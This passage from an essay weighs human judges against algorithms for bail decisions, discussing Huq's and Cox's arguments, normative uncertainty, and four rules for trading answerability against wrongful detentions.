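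If he is right, the burglary defendant cannot demand the machine merely because it is more accurate. A country that accepts some wrongful convictions to save money on jurors can hardly refuse to accept any wrongful detentions for the sake of answerable judges. But to be consistent, if it spends heavily on lawyers for bail hearings because wrongful detention is a grave injustice, it can't treat 300 wrongful detentions as trivial when it wants to keep its judges.

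Huq agrees that nobody has a right to a perfectly accurate procedure, but he concludes that nobody has a general right to a human decision either. (Susienka lists Huq as an advocate of such a right, but Huq's article argues against it.) He notes that American constitutional law requires a process that keeps the risk of error acceptably low across all cases, not a correct decision in each one. For tasks that both humans and machines can perform, he thinks machines will often make fewer errors of both kinds, so an interest in accuracy gives people no reason to demand a human.

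Huq also considers whether people have an interest in taking part in decisions about them, even when doing so doesn't change the result. He is sceptical, partly because the law seldom protects this interest for its own sake. The American right to a lawyer, for example, mostly protects a defendant's choice of who will speak for him, rather than his wish to speak. Huq treats existing law as a rough guide to how much an interest matters. But it is a poor guide to how much having a human judge matters, because the law had no need to protect that interest while every judge was human.

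Huq tentatively proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. The machine should not depend on flawed data, and it should meet the industry's common standards and respect privacy, equality and due process, though he leaves the details to later work. He adds that machines may sometimes protect dignity better than people do. Users of an automated therapist have said they don't feel judged, and people claiming welfare might find a computer less humiliating than an official. If so, we should subtract this advantage from the value of an answerable judge.

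A right of this kind would do little for a man whom a well-calibrated machine wrongly jails, because he could complain only if the machine worked badly in general. Huq also limits his argument to decisions that machines can make well. He excludes decisions with an ethical component but includes bail, which he regards as a prediction. If Tasioulas is right that a bail court must also weigh the seriousness of the charge and the needs of dependants, a human should decide bail by Huq's standard.

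### The Better Decision Argument

Cox calls reasoning like Huq's the "Better Decision Argument". Its proponents argue that people who hope for fairness, respect, attention to their particular case or anything else from a human judge are really asking for a decision with those qualities. They say that engineers should fix biased machines, and that if a machine treats people as numbers, many officials do too. On this view, the choice between human and machine depends only on which decides better.

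Answerability fits badly into this argument, because it is a relation between the judge and the defendant, not a quality of the decision. Cox objects instead that we often don't know what a better decision would be. She calls this normative uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what one ought to do, and it can remain even when we know all the facts. Suppose city officials know exactly how likely the defendant is to flee and what jail would do to his daughter. They may still not know how much her needs should count. Calibration can't settle this, because engineers first have to know which errors matter more.

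Cox argues that programming the machine to follow only the most plausible theory is irrational for two reasons. First, if that theory permits either decision and a rival theory permits only release, the court should release the man, because both theories permit that. A machine that considers only the favoured theory might jail him. Second, the machine would ignore how serious a mistake could be. Suppose the city is 90 per cent confident that the daughter's needs are irrelevant, in which case releasing her father would be a minor mistake, and gives a 10 per cent chance to a theory on which jailing him would be a terrible one. If the terrible mistake is 20 times as bad as the minor one, the expected badness of jailing him is 0.1 × 20 = 2, and that of releasing him is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The court should release him, even though it thinks the theory in favour of release is probably false.

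Cox admits that real cases are harder, because rival theories may not measure mistakes on the same scale, and nobody has solved that problem. Her objection is strongest against machines with a fixed rule or goal. Engineers might build a machine that takes several theories into account, and she thinks machines could help judges do the same. We also don't yet know that human judges handle this uncertainty well, and many of them may just pick one theory too.

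Cox's argument even weakens one reason for preferring human judges. A judge who releases the man because of a 10 per cent chance that jailing him would be terrible is unlikely to say so in her written opinion. She will instead set out the legal case for release as if she accepted it. Her stated reasons then differ from her actual ones, although she is neither biased nor careless. Tasioulas wants judges to explain their decisions by giving the reasons they acted on, but Cox thinks rational judges often won't.

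The city is also uncertain about the value of answerability. Suppose it thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that a judge's answerability has no value apart from results, and a 30 per cent chance that it is worth ten days in jail. The expected value of answerability is then three days, slightly more than the 2.7 the original example requires. Even someone who thinks Volokh is probably right might then have reason to keep the judges. But this reasoning gives too much weight to extreme views. If there were even a 1 per cent chance that no gain in accuracy could justify a machine judge, the city might have to keep its judges however many mistakes they made.

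### Four ways to decide

A city could adopt any of four rules. It could give human judges absolute priority over accuracy, keep them until the machine's advantage passed a fixed threshold, trade answerability off against accuracy as in the sums above, or let each defendant choose. The table shows how these rules apply if human judges wrongly jail 12 per cent of the people they should release, an answerable judge is worth two days in jail, a wrongful detention lasts 90 days, and the fixed threshold is five percentage points.

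| Rule | Machine wrongly jails 11 per cent | Machine wrongly jails 9 per cent | Machine wrongly jails 4 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute priority | Judge | Judge | Judge |
| Threshold | Judge | Judge | Machine |
| Trade-off | Judge | Machine | Machine |
| Defendant's choice | Whichever he prefers | Whichever he prefers | Whichever he prefers |

Absolute priority is the hardest of these to defend. Susienka holds that in some cases a machine's decision "would itself be an injustice", even if experts agreed that it was correct. But that injustice need not be worse than every other. If the machine wrongly jailed only ten people in 10,000, keeping the judges would mean wrongly jailing 1,190 more, which is also an injustice. Respect for rational autonomy can't easily support absolute priority, since someone in jail has very little control over his own life.

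A threshold is more practical. A city cannot dismiss and rehire its judges each time a company improves its software, and small differences in estimated error rates may not be real. But any particular threshold will seem arbitrary. With a limit of five percentage points, the city would accept 499 additional wrongful detentions to keep its judges but not 501. Laws often draw such lines, as they do with the voting age. To decide roughly where to draw this one, the city would still have to ask how much an answerable judge is worth.

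The trade-off rule addresses this question, but it weighs the sum of small benefits to many people against a great harm to a few. This is less troubling if every defendant runs the same additional risk, because each can then see it as a reasonable bargain. Suppose instead that all 300 extra mistakes are made in the cases of 2,000 defendants from one neighbourhood. An answerable judge would then have to be worth 13.5 days to each of them, while the other 8,000 would get one at no additional risk. The city should therefore do the calculation for each group as well as for all defendants together.

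It is also unclear how to measure the value. We could ask a defendant how many days in jail he would accept to get a human judge, or how many fewer days he would demand for giving her up. The two answers may differ widely. Huq cites research which found that people valued their privacy differently depending on whether they were asked to sell it or to pay for it.

If defendants can choose between a judge and an algorithm, nobody else has to measure how much being judged by a person is worth. Defendants who think an answerable judge is worth the extra risk can choose one, and those who only want to go home can choose the algorithm. But both options must be realistic. If the algorithm decides today and the judge in two weeks, a defendant will probably choose the algorithm even if he would much prefer a judge. Defendants would also need to know the error rates for people like them.

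The greater difficulty is that victims have no say. A defendant who plans to flee will choose the judge if she is easier to fool than the machine, so the people the machine would be most useful for detaining could avoid it. This rule therefore best suits decisions whose mistakes mainly harm the person who chooses.

A city might instead let the machine release people but not jail them, and send everyone it would jail to a judge who decides afresh. In the example where judge and machine would both wrongly jail the same 600 people, only those 600 would go to jail by mistake, fewer than under either alone. A judge could answer for every decision to jail someone. But either the judge or the machine could now wrongly release someone dangerous. Deciding alone, the machine would wrongly release 200 of the 2,000 dangerous defendants and the judge 300. If 100 people were in both groups, the city would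 wrongly release 400, twice as many as with the machine alone. The judge would also have to avoid assuming that a defendant is dangerous because the machine sent him to her.
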